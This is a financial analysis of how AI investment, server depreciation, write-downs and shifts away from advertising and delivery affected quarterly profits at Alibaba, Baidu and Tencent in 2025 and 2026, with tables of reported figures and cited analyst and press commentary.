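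It shows a very different pattern from December. Adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 11.5bn. The loss in AI Labs and Applications grew by RMB 10.6bn, from RMB 3.2bn to RMB 13.9bn, which Alibaba attributed to investment in AI capabilities and the higher cost of running models for the Qwen app. Results in the remaining "All others" businesses worsened by RMB 4.0bn from the year before. E-commerce profit fell by only RMB 0.2bn, and cloud profit rose by RMB 3.2bn.

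The loss on AI models and applications grew by an amount equal to 92% of the fall in adjusted EBITA. Subtracting the improvement in the cloud division, which also sells AI, leaves a net decline of RMB 7.4bn, or 65% of the fall. The 65% figure is a fairer measure of AI as a business, although the cloud division also earns money from ordinary computing and storage.

Product development expenses rose by RMB 7.5bn, or 50%, because of spending on technology infrastructure and research staff, after hardly moving in the December quarter. Sales and marketing expenses fell by RMB 5.6bn, but Alibaba had started to deduct certain subsidies from revenue instead of counting them as marketing. The change reduced customer management revenue by about RMB 7.5bn, judging by the gap between its published fall of 7% and like-for-like growth of 1%. If Alibaba had still counted all of that money as marketing,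 sales and marketing expenses would have risen by about RMB 2bn. Adjusted EBITA is the same under either method.

The 75% fall in reported profit, the June quarter's best-known figure, overstates what AI cost. Reported profit fell by RMB 31.9bn, about three times the increase in the AI division's loss. As well as lower adjusted EBITA, Alibaba had RMB 8.4bn less interest and investment income and RMB 3.9bn more tax. Write-downs and similar items cost another RMB 8.7bn. They included RMB 4.5bn of goodwill and a provision for a €550m fine that the European Commission had imposed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

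BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026), a Reuters story, linked the quarter's lower-than-forecast adjusted profit to heavy capital expenditure. But capital expenditure reduces profit only through depreciation. The line that includes depreciation rose by RMB 4.9bn, from RMB 6.9bn to RMB 11.8bn, and part of it belongs to the cloud division, whose profit more than doubled. Servers were therefore becoming a substantial cost, but most of the effect of that quarter's purchases on profit would come later.

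### The September quarter

Alibaba's profit rose sharply in the September quarter of 2026, partly because the same quarter a year earlier had been so weak. In that quarter, at the height of the delivery war, adjusted EBITA had fallen 78% to RMB 9.1bn. Morningstar had expected a better result and blamed both delivery losses and spending on AI models and applications. The 78% fall implies that Alibaba earned about RMB 41bn in the September quarter of 2024. Adjusted EBITA of RMB 32.6bn in the September quarter of 2026 was still about a fifth below that.

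The 213% rise in reported profit is an even poorer guide to how the business performed. 东方财富网's *从最新季报看互联网大厂AI转型现状* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily, pointed out that the rise came mainly from investment gains. Adjusted profit rose by 92% to RMB 19.9bn, well short of the RMB 26.6bn that analysts had forecast.

The reason for that shortfall is disputed. Proactive linked it to AI in the headline of *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026). UBS expected the cause to be a one-off tax item, which fits the accounts better. Alibaba deducts the cost of AI staff, marketing and servers before calculating adjusted EBITA, which was 16% above the forecast in the UBS note. Something further down the income statement, such as tax, must therefore have caused the miss. AI certainly reduced profit in the quarter, but analysts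 had already allowed for that.

Adjusted EBITA rose by RMB 23.6bn. E-commerce contributed RMB 27.6bn and the cloud division about RMB 4.8bn, a total of RMB 32.4bn, so the rest of the company must have done about RMB 9bn worse than a year earlier. Most of the losses in the rest of the company came from AI Labs and Applications, which lost RMB 10.5bn, while "All others" lost RMB 3.3bn.

### AI replaces delivery as the larger loss

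AI's share of the pressure on profit grew as delivery losses shrank. In the September quarter of 2025, delivery may have lost as much as RMB 37bn, several times what the AI labs and applications could have lost. A year later, the AI division's loss of RMB 10.5bn was larger than UBS's estimate of RMB 9bn for delivery. AI's share also grew because its own loss more than quadrupled between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026.

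But the AI loss fell by RMB 3.4bn between the June and September quarters of 2026, when managers said they had held back on promoting and subsidising AI applications. The AI and cloud divisions together lost RMB 0.8bn in the June quarter of 2025, RMB 8.2bn in the June quarter of 2026 and about RMB 1.7bn in the September quarter of 2026.

The combined figure is more reliable than the cloud division's profit or the AI division's loss alone. About RMB 14bn of the cloud division's RMB 61bn revenue in the September quarter came from other parts of Alibaba, probably including the model developers. If the cloud division charges the developers a high price for computing power, its profit looks better and the AI division's loss looks worse, but Alibaba's total profit doesn't change.

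Cutting delivery losses cannot raise profit by as much again. Alibaba's managers aim to halve the losses in the next year and make the business profitable by the year to March 2029. Halving a loss of about RMB 9bn a quarter would add about RMB 4.5bn to quarterly profit, a sixth of what e-commerce gained in the year to September 2026. After that, growth in Alibaba's profit will depend much more on whether cloud earnings rise faster than the cost of its models and assistants.

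## Baidu: lost advertising, written-down servers and the move to AI

Higher AI spending explains little of the fall in Baidu's operating profit in the December quarter, when revenue shrank and most costs hardly changed. AI hurt profit more in other ways: the AI business raised Baidu's expenses for the full year 2025, older computing equipment lost much of its value, and during 2026 cloud services replaced advertising that had earned more.

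### The fall in operating profit

Operating profit fell by RMB 2.4bn. The income statement in Baidu's December-quarter announcement shows where the money went (in RMB billion):

| Item | December quarter 2024 | December quarter 2025 | Effect on operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34.12 | 32.74 | −1.38 |
| Cost of revenue | 18.01 | 18.28 | −0.26 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 6.68 | 7.39 | −0.71 |
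| Research and development | 5.52 | 5.59 | −0.08 |
| Operating profit | 3.92 | 1.48 | −2.43 |

Lower revenue accounts for 57% of the fall. Cost of revenue, which includes the cost of running servers for customers, rose by RMB 0.26bn, but all of the increase came from the video service iQIYI. It fell by RMB 0.14bn in the rest of the company, which Baidu calls its general business. AI costs may still have risen there if advertising costs, such as payments to other sites for search traffic, fell at the same time.

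Selling and administrative costs rose more than the other expenses. Baidu attributed their rise from the previous quarter mainly to expected credit losses, the allowance for customers who may not pay, but did not identify the customers. Unpaid invoices grew by 28% during 2025, from RMB 10.1bn to RMB 13.0bn, while revenue fell by 3%. That would fit a shift towards business customers who pay after receiving a service, so the credit losses may be indirectly connected with the cloud business.

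Research expenses barely changed from a year earlier, and would probably have fallen without severance pay. Baidu spent RMB 0.7bn on severance across the company and gave it as the main reason research expenses rose from the September quarter. Over the whole of 2025, research expenses fell by 8%, to RMB 20.4bn, because Baidu spent less on staff. The general business had about 31,000 employees at the end of September, according to AllMind's machine-made transcript, *Q3 2025 Baidu Inc Earnings Call*. Three months later it had about 29,000, according to Statementdog's transcript of the next call, *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

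Research expenses and cost of revenue together rose by RMB 0.34bn. Even if all of that was AI spending, it would explain 14% of the fall in operating profit. Baidu's chief financial officer, Haijian He, said on the February call that the company had invested more than RMB 100bn in AI since March 2023 and would continue at the same intensity. But steady spending doesn't explain a 42% fall in profit, because it lowers profit in both years.

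### The currency loss in adjusted profit

The 42% fall was in adjusted profit, which also includes items unrelated to operations. The largest of these was the effect of exchange rates. Baidu excludes gains and losses on long-term investments from adjusted profit but includes those on currencies. It made a currency gain of RMB 1.7bn in the December quarter of 2024 and a loss of RMB 1.1bn a year later. The difference of RMB 2.7bn is almost as large as the RMB 2.8bn fall in adjusted profit. With the same currency gain as a year earlier, adjusted profit would have been about RMB 6.6bn before any effect on tax, a fall of 1%.

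Baidu's business did not hold up. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes currency movements, severance and share-based pay, fell by 41%, from RMB 5.0bn to RMB 3.0bn. Better results from investments and other items, together with lower tax, added about RMB 2.0bn to adjusted profit and made up for most of the currency loss. The two percentages are close by coincidence, and the 41% fall is the better guide to how the business performed.

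### Rising costs over the whole year

The argument that AI costs reduced profit is stronger for 2025 as a whole. Excluding the write-down, operating profit fell by RMB 10.9bn, from RMB 21.3bn to RMB 10.4bn. Cost of revenue rose by RMB 6.3bn, equal to 58% of that fall, and Baidu attributed the increase mainly to its AI-powered business. Lower revenue reduced profit by another RMB 4.0bn.

Most of this increase had happened by the end of 2024, so a comparison of the two December quarters does not show it. Cost of revenue averaged RMB 16.0bn a quarter in the first nine months of 2024 and rose to RMB 18.0bn in the fourth quarter. It stayed between RMB 17.5bn and RMB 18.4bn in every quarter of 2025.

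Some of the extra cost came from providing services that customers bought. Revenue from the AI-powered business rose by RMB 13.0bn in 2025, to RMB 40.0bn, and supplying more computing power requires more servers and electricity. Revenue from the rest of the general business fell by RMB 15.2bn in the same year. If that revenue had stayed level, Baidu would probably have earned more in 2025 than in 2024, even with the higher AI costs.

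### The write-down of September 2025

The RMB 16.2bn write-down was larger than Baidu's capital expenditure for 2025, RMB 12.1bn. In its September-quarter announcement, Baidu (2025) described it as a loss on the "Core asset group", meaning the company's long-lived assets outside iQIYI. According to AllMind, Baidu told analysts that it had reviewed its infrastructure while investing in newer AI technology, and that some existing equipment no longer met its requirements for computing efficiency. It added that the write-down also covered assets other than infrastructure.

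By a rough estimate from the balance sheet, a little over half of the write-down fell on fixed assets, such as servers and buildings, and the rest on other kinds of asset. Baidu began 2025 with RMB 30.1bn of fixed assets. Over nine months, capital expenditure added about RMB 10.1bn, and depreciation and amortisation removed about RMB 6.1bn. That should have left about RMB 34bn, but the accounts showed RMB 25.5bn. Advance payments for equipment could distort this estimate.

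Baidu leaves such charges out of adjusted profit because they involve no cash and, in its view, fall outside its regular results. He called this write-down a one-time charge. But Baidu had paid for the equipment in earlier years, and if AI chips keep improving as quickly as they have, the servers it buys now may lose their value early too. Spread over the three years before September 2025, the write-down would have lowered operating profit by about RMB 1.3bn a quarter, compared with adjusted operating profit of RMB 3.0bn in the December quarter.

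The write-down also improved the next quarter's results. He listed a 28% rise in the general business's adjusted operating profit from the previous quarter among the achievements of the December quarter. That profit rose by RMB 0.61bn, from RMB 2.23bn to RMB 2.84bn, while the business's depreciation and amortisation fell by RMB 0.47bn, equal to about three quarters of the improvement. Its profit before depreciation and amortisation (adjusted EBITDA) rose by only 3%.

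Lower depreciation also makes the comparison with 2024 look better. If company-wide depreciation had stayed at the September quarter's RMB 2.2bn instead of dropping to RMB 1.8bn, adjusted operating profit would have fallen by about 50% from a year earlier, not 41%.

Baidu's reported profit for the full year fell by 76%, from RMB 23.8bn to RMB 5.6bn. Baidu calculated that it would have been RMB 19.4bn without the write-down, which therefore accounts for about three quarters of the fall. Someone who looks only at adjusted profit, or only at the December quarter, will miss the write-down, which may be Baidu's largest single cost from AI.

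### New reporting categories

Baidu also changed how it presents its revenue during this period. In November 2025 it introduced an "AI-native view", which groups AI products from across the company, and promised to keep publishing results in the old form too. Three months later it divided its general business, formerly called Baidu Core, into the AI-powered business, a legacy business consisting mainly of traditional advertising, and others. The December-quarter income statement showed only total revenue, whereas the previous one had listed online marketing separately. Online marketing is the most useful figure for following Baidu's advertising, and Baidu was publishing it again by the September quarter of 2026.

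The company also began to explain its quarterly results by comparing them with the previous quarter instead of the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue in the December quarter was up 5% from the previous quarter but down 4% from a year earlier.

Besides the AI cloud, the AI-powered business includes two quite different activities, AI applications and AI-native marketing. The applications include Baidu Wenku, a document library, and Baidu Drive, an online storage service. Baidu has added AI functions to both. AI-native marketing consists of advertising products such as computer-generated presenters ("digital humans") and chatbots that answer an advertiser's customers.

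AI-native marketing makes the growth of Baidu's AI business hard to interpret. If an advertiser stops buying ordinary search ads and spends the same money on a digital human, legacy revenue falls and AI revenue rises, but Baidu earns no more than before. Revenue from AI-native marketing rose from RMB 2.4bn in 2024 to RMB 9.8bn in 2025, an increase that made up more than half of the growth in the AI-powered business. In the September quarter of 2025 it rose by 262%, yet total online marketing revenue, which includes it, fell by 18% to RMB 15.3bn, so the remaining advertising revenue must have fallen by about 30%. To the extent that customers only changed products, the fall in legacy revenue overstates the loss of advertising, and the growth in AI-powered revenue overstates the gain by the same amount.

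The contribution of robotaxis to Baidu's AI-powered business is also unclear. Chief executive Robin Li counted the driverless taxi service Apollo Go as part of that business on the February call, but cloud infrastructure, applications and marketing made up RMB 39.8bn of its RMB 40.0bn in revenue in 2025. Either the taxis brought in very little or Baidu records most of their revenue elsewhere.

### AI answers and search advertising

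Statements by Baidu's own managers lend some support to Caixin's argument that AI was eroding the advertising business. Rong Luo, who runs Baidu's search engine and main app, said in November 2025 that nearly 70% of mobile search result pages contained AI-generated content. According to AllMind, he told analysts that Baidu was putting users' experience ahead of earning money from these pages, and that this would inevitably reduce revenue and margins in the near term. A year later, Baidu attributed a fall in AI-native marketing revenue to this same priority, the economy and changing competition, according to *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Baidu did not say in either statement how much advertising it had lost to AI answers.

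In the year to September 2025, Baidu's online marketing revenue fell by 18% even though its app's monthly users rose by 1%, to 708 million. Baidu was therefore earning about 19% less advertising revenue per user. AI answers could have caused that, but so could the weak economy and competition from short-video apps.

The following year, however, app users fell 15% to 604 million, according to *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报. Online marketing revenue fell 22%, from RMB 15.3bn to RMB 11.9bn, so revenue per user fell by only about 9%. By this estimate, the loss of users explains roughly RMB 2.1bn of the RMB 3.4bn decline, leaving about RMB 1.3bn to be explained by AI answers, weak demand and competition for advertisers' budgets combined. The split is approximate because losing people who rarely used the app would have reduced advertising revenue very little.

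Many of the lost users may have gone to other companies' AI assistants. ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited in 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). This Chinese business commentary argues that younger people now take their questions to Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao or the social app Xiaohongshu instead of a search engine. If so, AI damaged Baidu's advertising, but Baidu could not have avoided this by spending less on AI. Its own AI answers may even have slowed the loss. Luo said that people who saw AI results searched more and were more likely to return, although people who search a lot may simply see more of those results.

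The timing also suggests that Baidu's AI answers were not the main problem in 2026. Luo expected the share of pages with AI content to stay at about 70%, because Baidu had already covered most of the searches where AI content was useful. If the share did stay there, wider use of AI answers can't explain why legacy revenue fell by another 24% in the year to September 2026. Better answers could still have reduced clicks on the pages that already had them. For 2025, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of AI answers from that of weak demand, so Caixin's explanation is plausible but unproven.

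### Revenue and profit in 2026

The AI-powered business made up 39% of general business revenue in the September quarter of 2025, 50% in the June quarter of 2026 and 53% in the September quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). Part of the increase came from the legacy business shrinking. If legacy revenue had stayed at its September 2025 level, the AI share would have been 47%.

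The table shows the main parts of the general business and three measures of profit (in RMB billion). The revenue figures for June are calculated from the growth rates that Baidu published for the September quarter.

| Item | September 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
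| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Legacy business | 12.5 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Adjusted operating profit, general business | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Reported profit, whole company | −11.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted profit, whole company | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Cloud infrastructure was the only part of the AI-powered business that grew in the year to September 2026. AI-native marketing, which Baidu had described in 2025 as a second source of growth for its advertising, shrank by 15%.

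Total revenue in the September quarter was RMB 30.8bn, down 1% from a year earlier. Baidu reported a profit of RMB 1.4bn, compared with a loss of RMB 11.2bn in the September quarter of 2025. The write-down caused that loss. Without it, Baidu would have made RMB 2.6bn in that quarter, so profit fell by about 45% on that basis. Adjusted profit, which excludes the write-down from both years, fell by 36%.

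In the last quarter of 2025, Baidu's cloud infrastructure revenue rose by RMB 4.0bn from a year earlier, which more than offset a RMB 3.4bn fall in online marketing revenue. Total revenue in the general business rose by 1%, but its gross profit fell by RMB 1.8bn because the gross margin dropped from 47.3% to 39.4%. According to 凤凰网, Baidu attributed the higher costs mainly to the cloud business and to payments for traffic. Cuts in selling, administrative and research expenses offset about RMB 1.3bn of the fall in gross profit.

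快马财媒 puts the gross margin on search advertising at more than 70%. At 70%, losing RMB 3.4bn of advertising would have cost Baidu RMB 2.4bn of gross profit. Since gross profit actually fell by RMB 1.8bn, the extra RMB 4.0bn of cloud revenue would have contributed about RMB 0.6bn. This result depends heavily on the assumed margin, and Baidu does not publish the cloud business's profit, but it is clear enough that Baidu needs to sell considerably more than one yuan of cloud services to replace the gross profit from each yuan of advertising it loses.

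This change caused only part of the weakness. The general business's adjusted operating profit fell by RMB 2.1bn between the June and September quarters. Higher selling and administrative costs accounted for about RMB 0.8bn of that fall. These costs rose mainly because of expected credit losses, as they did in the December quarter. Adjusted profit fell by only RMB 0.2bn between the June and September quarters, because gains on debt investments and a lower tax bill offset most of the decline.

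Depreciation is the most direct evidence that AI investment was reducing Baidu's profit by late 2026. Adjusted EBITDA was RMB 4.49bn and adjusted operating profit was RMB 1.71bn, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). The difference, RMB 2.8bn, is depreciation and amortisation. It had been RMB 2.2bn in the quarter of the write-down and RMB 1.8bn in the quarter after it, so within a year Baidu's purchases had more than offset the reduction from the write-down. Adjusted EBITDA was almost the same as a year earlier, so the rise in depreciation and amortisation accounts for the whole fall in adjusted operating profit, from RMB 2.2bn to RMB 1.7bn.

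That charge will probably keep growing. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's capital expenditure totalled RMB 18.7bn in the June and September quarters of 2026. If all of it went on servers with a five-year life, it would add about RMB 0.9bn to depreciation every quarter, and the September quarter's results included only part of that.

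## Tencent: from rising profit to a fall as AI costs grew

Tencent's profit rose in the December quarter of 2025 because its games, advertising and cloud services gained more than its new AI products cost. By the September quarter of 2026, those products cost about twice as much, the older businesses were growing more slowly, and adjusted operating profit was 6% lower than a year earlier. Adjusted operating profit leaves out share-based pay, some donations and the amortisation of assets from acquisitions.

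Tencent wants investors to treat the new products as an investment and to judge the rest of the company without them. Its figures look much better with those products excluded, so it matters whether excluding them is justified.

### The December quarter

Gross profit grew by RMB 17.6bn from a year earlier, and the gross margin widened from 53% to 56%. Tencent gave these figures for each business in its December-quarter announcement (in RMB billion, with margins in brackets):

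| Business | December quarter 2024 | December quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Games, subscriptions and other digital services | 44.2 (56%) | 53.5 (60%) |
| Advertising | 20.2 (58%) | 24.6 (60%) |
| Payments, financial services and cloud | 26.5 (47%) | 30.9 (51%) |
| Others | −0.2 (−7%) | −0.7 (−26%) |
| Total gross profit | 90.7 (53%) | 108.3 (56%) |

Tencent earned more from games it develops itself, which have high margins. Its advertising business benefited from Weixin's search function and short-video service, Video Accounts. The cloud business grew large enough to gain economies of scale.

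Tencent's gross profit was about RMB 6.1bn higher than it would have been at the previous year's margin. That gain covered most of the RMB 7bn that Tencent spent on new AI products in the quarter. Selling, administrative and research costs rose by RMB 7.6bn, less than half of the increase in gross profit, and operating profit rose by RMB 8.9bn.

### What the RMB 18bn covers

The RMB 7bn, and the RMB 18bn for the whole of 2025, covered the costs of only two products, the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao assistant. According to Moomoo, Martin Lau told analysts in March that the figures excluded the costs of providing AI chips to cloud customers and of using AI in existing services. The engineers who improve ad targeting, for example, count as a cost of the advertising business. Tencent's total AI costs were therefore higher, but the company did not say by how much.

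Adding the RMB 18bn to capital expenditure would count some money twice, because the RMB 18bn presumably includes depreciation on servers for training Hunyuan.

Lau's pledge to more than double the spending in 2026 implied at least RMB 36bn, or RMB 9bn a quarter. That was 29% above the December quarter's rate, so more than half of the increase had already happened. He planned to pay for it from rising profit in the existing businesses. On the same call, James Mitchell warned that profit might grow more slowly than revenue and said management would be comfortable with that. Lau expected little revenue from the new products at first, because consumers in China are less willing than Americans to pay for AI subscriptions and companies there do not pay high prices for coding agents.

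### The case for calling it investment

Lau described the spending as "conceptually similar to investment in affiliates or to CapEx". But pay and advertising reduce profit immediately, unlike buying a server or a stake in another company. Lin called this the central debate in the results.

The distinction matters because many investors value a company at a multiple of its current profit. The investment research firm Dolphin Research wrote on 东方财富网 that, before its November results, Tencent traded at about 11 times its expected adjusted profit for 2026. At that multiple, and ignoring tax, an AI cost of RMB 10bn a year lowers the company's value by RMB 110bn. If the cost lasts only three years, the company loses at most RMB 30bn, even if the products fail completely.

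Lau's main precedent for the new AI products was Tencent Cloud. It entered the market late and made large losses, then broke even in 2024 and earned an adjusted operating profit of RMB 5bn in 2025. He regarded the early losses as a fixed sum Tencent had to spend to create the business, and expected the AI products to follow the same path.

Tencent has also shown some willingness to limit what it spends on individual products. The commentator 卫夕指北, in *WorkBuddy存在感极强* (2026), quoted Mitchell as saying in August that Tencent had moved resources to WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work, and lowered the priority of some other new products. The business news outlet 第一财经, in *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), reported that managers said in November that Xiaowei, the AI assistant inside Weixin, would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had cost earlier in the year, even if all 1.4 billion Weixin users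 had access to it.

The computing equipment may also hold its value. Wallstreetcn reported that Lau said in August that Tencent could sell some of the computing capacity it had ordered for at least 30% more than it had paid a few months earlier. Such sales would limit the loss on hardware if the products failed, but Tencent could not recover its spending on salaries or advertising this way.

### The case against

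Many of the costs will recur for as long as Tencent competes in AI, because each new model needs researchers and computing power, and a company that skips a generation may fall behind. Tencent released a preview of Hy3 (Hy is the new name for its Hunyuan models) in April 2026, the full version in July and Hy4 in November. It also plans a Hy5.

The computing power needed to serve users is also a running cost that grows with use, and WorkBuddy was processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day by November. Tencent spent RMB 32.4bn on research in the September quarter, according to the technology news site 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Dolphin Research calculated that RMB 15.4bn of this went on costs other than pay, almost RMB 5bn more than in the June quarter, and thought the increase came mainly from rented computing power and depreciation.

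Tencent Cloud is also a weaker precedent than it first appears. It became profitable after Tencent restructured it in 2022, dropping low-value work such as reselling other companies' products and giving up several quarters of revenue growth. Tencent might do the equivalent in AI by no longer competing for the best model, but Lau wants its models to match the best available. Losses are also easier to describe as a fixed sum once they have ended. Lau did not give the cloud unit's accumulated losses, so one year's profit of RMB 5bn cannot show whether the business has earned back its cost.

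Another weakness is that Tencent decides which products count as new. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) listed Hy, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the coding tool CodeBuddy and the agent QClaw. Three months later the list included Xiaowei and no longer named QClaw. Xiaowei works inside Weixin, so Tencent could equally have treated it as an improvement to an existing service. Counting it as new removes its costs from the results of the older businesses, but those businesses may still benefit if it brings Weixin more advertising or sales. Tencent does not explain in the announcements how it divides the cost of models and computing power that the new products and older businesses share.

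The figures that exclude new AI products are useful for judging the older businesses, but they overstate what Tencent earns for its shareholders. If the spending is an upfront investment, it should eventually fall or bring in enough revenue to cover itself. Lau said in November that the computing infrastructure Tencent builds in 2026 and 2027 would still serve it in 2028, when its finances should clearly improve. Until then, rising costs are consistent with both views.

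### AI and advertising income

Tencent has better evidence of a return from AI in its existing businesses, especially advertising. Its advertising revenue grew by 19% in 2025, compared with 14% for the industry, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the March call, *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). AI models predict which advertisement a user is most likely to respond to. If the predictions are good, advertisers sell more for the same money and will pay Tencent a higher price. In the December quarter, advertising revenue rose by 17% although Tencent showed only slightly more advertisements, so most of the growth came from higher prices.

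Morningstar's *Tencent Earnings* similarly attributed the 21% growth in advertising in the September quarter of 2025 to an upgraded advertising model and new tools that automate campaigns. Advertisers put about 30% of their spending through one such tool, AIM+, in the March quarter of 2026.

This evidence makes it likely that AI raised advertising income, but it doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes. Tencent says advertising prices also rose because of advertisements that lead directly to a shop or game inside Weixin. Advertisers who use AIM+ might have spent the same money without it. Advertising growth sped up from 17% in the December quarter to 20% in the March quarter, but part of the increase may have come from a recovery in e-commerce advertising. Online shopping platforms had temporarily moved money from advertising to subsidies in the December quarter, and they were among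 the advertisers whose spending grew notably in the March quarter.

Tencent's advertising revenue grew five percentage points faster than the industry's, which gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution. On 2024 advertising revenue of RMB 121.4bn, that extra growth equals about RMB 6.1bn, or RMB 3.5bn of gross profit at Tencent's 2025 advertising margin. AI's contribution could be smaller, because users also spent over 20% more time on Video Accounts and Tencent showed slightly more advertisements. It could also be larger, because competitors use AI too and their gains are part of the industry average. A controlled test in which a random group of users still saw advertisements chosen by the old model would give a much better estimate, but Tencent's results announcements do not include one.

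AI also makes the advertising business more expensive to run. In the June quarter of 2026, an extra RMB 7.8bn of advertising revenue added RMB 4.4bn to gross profit. In the September quarter, an extra RMB 6.8bn added RMB 2.0bn, and the advertising margin fell to 52% from 57% a year earlier. Gross profit would have been RMB 1.8bn higher if the margin had stayed at 57%. Tencent attributed the lower margin to AI operating costs and to content for short dramas. Under Lau's March definition, AI costs in advertising are not counted as costs of the new AI products.

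### The cost of new AI products in 2026

From March 2026 Tencent published adjusted operating profit both with and without its new AI products. The difference is their net cost, because the second figure removes their revenue as well as their expenses. For the June quarter, Tencent's *Results for the Three and Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives RMB 75.6bn with the products and RMB 86.1bn without them, a net cost of RMB 10.5bn. The table shows all four quarters (in RMB billion, with changes from a year earlier):

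| Quarter | Adjusted operating profit | Without new AI products | Net cost of new AI products | Adjusted profit | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 69.5 (up 17%) | about 76.5 | 7 | 64.7 (up 17%) | 58.3 (up 14%) |
| March 2026 | 75.6 (up 9%) | 84.4 (up 17%) | 8.8 | 67.9 (up 11%) | 58.1 (up 21%) |
| June 2026 | 75.6 (up 9%) | 86.1 (up 19%) | 10.5 | 68.4 (up 9%) | 56.0 (up 0.7%) |
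| September 2026 | 68.1 (down 6%) | 83.3 (up 8%) | 15.2 | 66.5 (down 6%) | 63.6 (up 0.8%) |

The December figure covers only Hunyuan and Yuanbao, and adding it back gives the RMB 76.5bn.

The growth rates make it possible to estimate the cost in earlier quarters. The older businesses' RMB 86.1bn was 19% more than a year before, so they earned about RMB 72.4bn in the June quarter of 2025. Tencent's adjusted operating profit that quarter was RMB 69.2bn, so the new products cost about RMB 3.1bn. The same calculation gives RMB 2.8bn for the March quarter of 2025 and RMB 4.6bn for the September quarter. With the RMB 7bn for December, the total is RMB 17.5bn. This is close to Lau's RMB 18bn, so the longer list of products does not seem to have changed the measure much.

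Lau planned to pay for AI from the growth of the older businesses. By these estimates, those businesses earned about RMB 12bn more in the March quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the new products cost RMB 6bn more. In the June quarter, the increases were about RMB 14bn and RMB 7bn. In the September quarter, the older businesses earned only RMB 6bn more, while the new products cost almost RMB 11bn more. Over the nine months as a whole, growth still covered the extra cost, and adjusted operating profit rose by 4%.

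The cost for the first nine months of 2026 was RMB 34.5bn, close to the RMB 36bn that Dolphin Research reported as Tencent's full-year guidance. If the December quarter costs as much as the September quarter, the total for the year will be about RMB 50bn. That would be 2.8 times the 2025 figure, compared with the 2.2 to 2.5 times that the Bernstein analysts had assumed.

### AI costs and slower games in the September quarter

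News reports gave different explanations for Tencent's weak September quarter, both consistent with its accounts. Caixin's Chinese edition attributed the lower profit to AI in its headline, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). *Abkühlung im Spielegeschäft bremst Tencent* (2026), in the Austrian magazine *trend*, attributed slower revenue growth to games, especially abroad.

Tencent's announcement for the quarter shows that gross profit still rose by RMB 7.1bn from a year earlier. But general and administrative costs, which include research, rose by RMB 9.8bn, from RMB 34.3bn to RMB 44.1bn. Research accounted for about RMB 9.5bn of that increase. Tencent attributed the higher research spending to upgrading the Hy models and to AI in Weixin and its other products.

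Games revenue grew by less than 5%, the slowest rate since early 2024, according to Dolphin Research. It rose by 11% in China and fell by 9% abroad, or by 4% abroad at constant exchange rates. In *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%*, published in the newspaper 每日经济新闻, 张 (2026) explained that the comparison with a year earlier was difficult because foreign games revenue had jumped by 43% in the September quarter of 2025, when several games from Tencent's studio Supercell became popular on social media and another large title came out. Foreign games revenue was roughly level with the June quarter of 2026, which suggests that the business had stopped growing but was not collapsing.

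AI was the larger cause of the fall in profit, but slower growth in games left Tencent with less profit to absorb the cost. Gross profit from games and other digital services still rose by RMB 4.4bn, partly because Tencent's own titles again made up more of the total. If that gross profit had grown by 14%, as in the June quarter, it would have been about RMB 3.8bn higher, enough to offset most of the RMB 4.5bn fall in adjusted operating profit. Keeping the cost of new AI products at the June quarter's RMB 10.5bn would have offset all of it.

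Tencent's revenue was RMB 3.2bn below the analysts' forecast given in 金融界's *腾讯：Q3营收低于预期，调整后净利同比下降6%* (2026), and its operating profit was RMB 7.4bn below. Even if all the missing revenue had been profit, it would explain only 43% of the shortfall in operating profit. The rest must have come from higher costs or other items.

Depreciation of property and equipment rose by 64%, from RMB 7.3bn to RMB 12.0bn, as the servers Tencent had bought since 2025 began to reduce its profit. Adjusted EBITDA also fell by 2%, so current expenses had risen too. Depreciation will keep growing because Tencent's capital expenditure increased sharply in 2026.

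Tencent's shares fell by about 6% the day after the results. In *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy*, the business commentator 降噪NoNoise (2026) wrote that investors used to worry that Tencent would spend too little on AI and now worried that it was spending too freely. Besides the lower profit, investors had also heard Lau warn on the results call that a shortage of advanced chips could delay the next model.

### Why reported profit still rose

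Reported profit rose by 0.8%, or RMB 0.5bn, in the September quarter even though operating profit fell by RMB 4.4bn. This was mainly because gains on investments and similar items increased from RMB 2.8bn to RMB 10.1bn. Tencent's share of profit from associated companies fell by RMB 3.4bn, offsetting almost half of that increase. Tax fell by RMB 0.7bn, mainly because of an overseas subsidiary. Adjusted profit, which excludes most investment items, fell by 6%.

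In the June quarter, by contrast, investments held back reported profit, which rose by only 0.7% while adjusted profit rose by 9%. An unlisted company in which Tencent owns a stake had issued convertible preferred shares. When the company became more valuable, so did those shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Tencent had to include its portion of that loss, and its share of associated companies' results went from a profit of RMB 4.5bn a year earlier to a loss of RMB 10.0bn.

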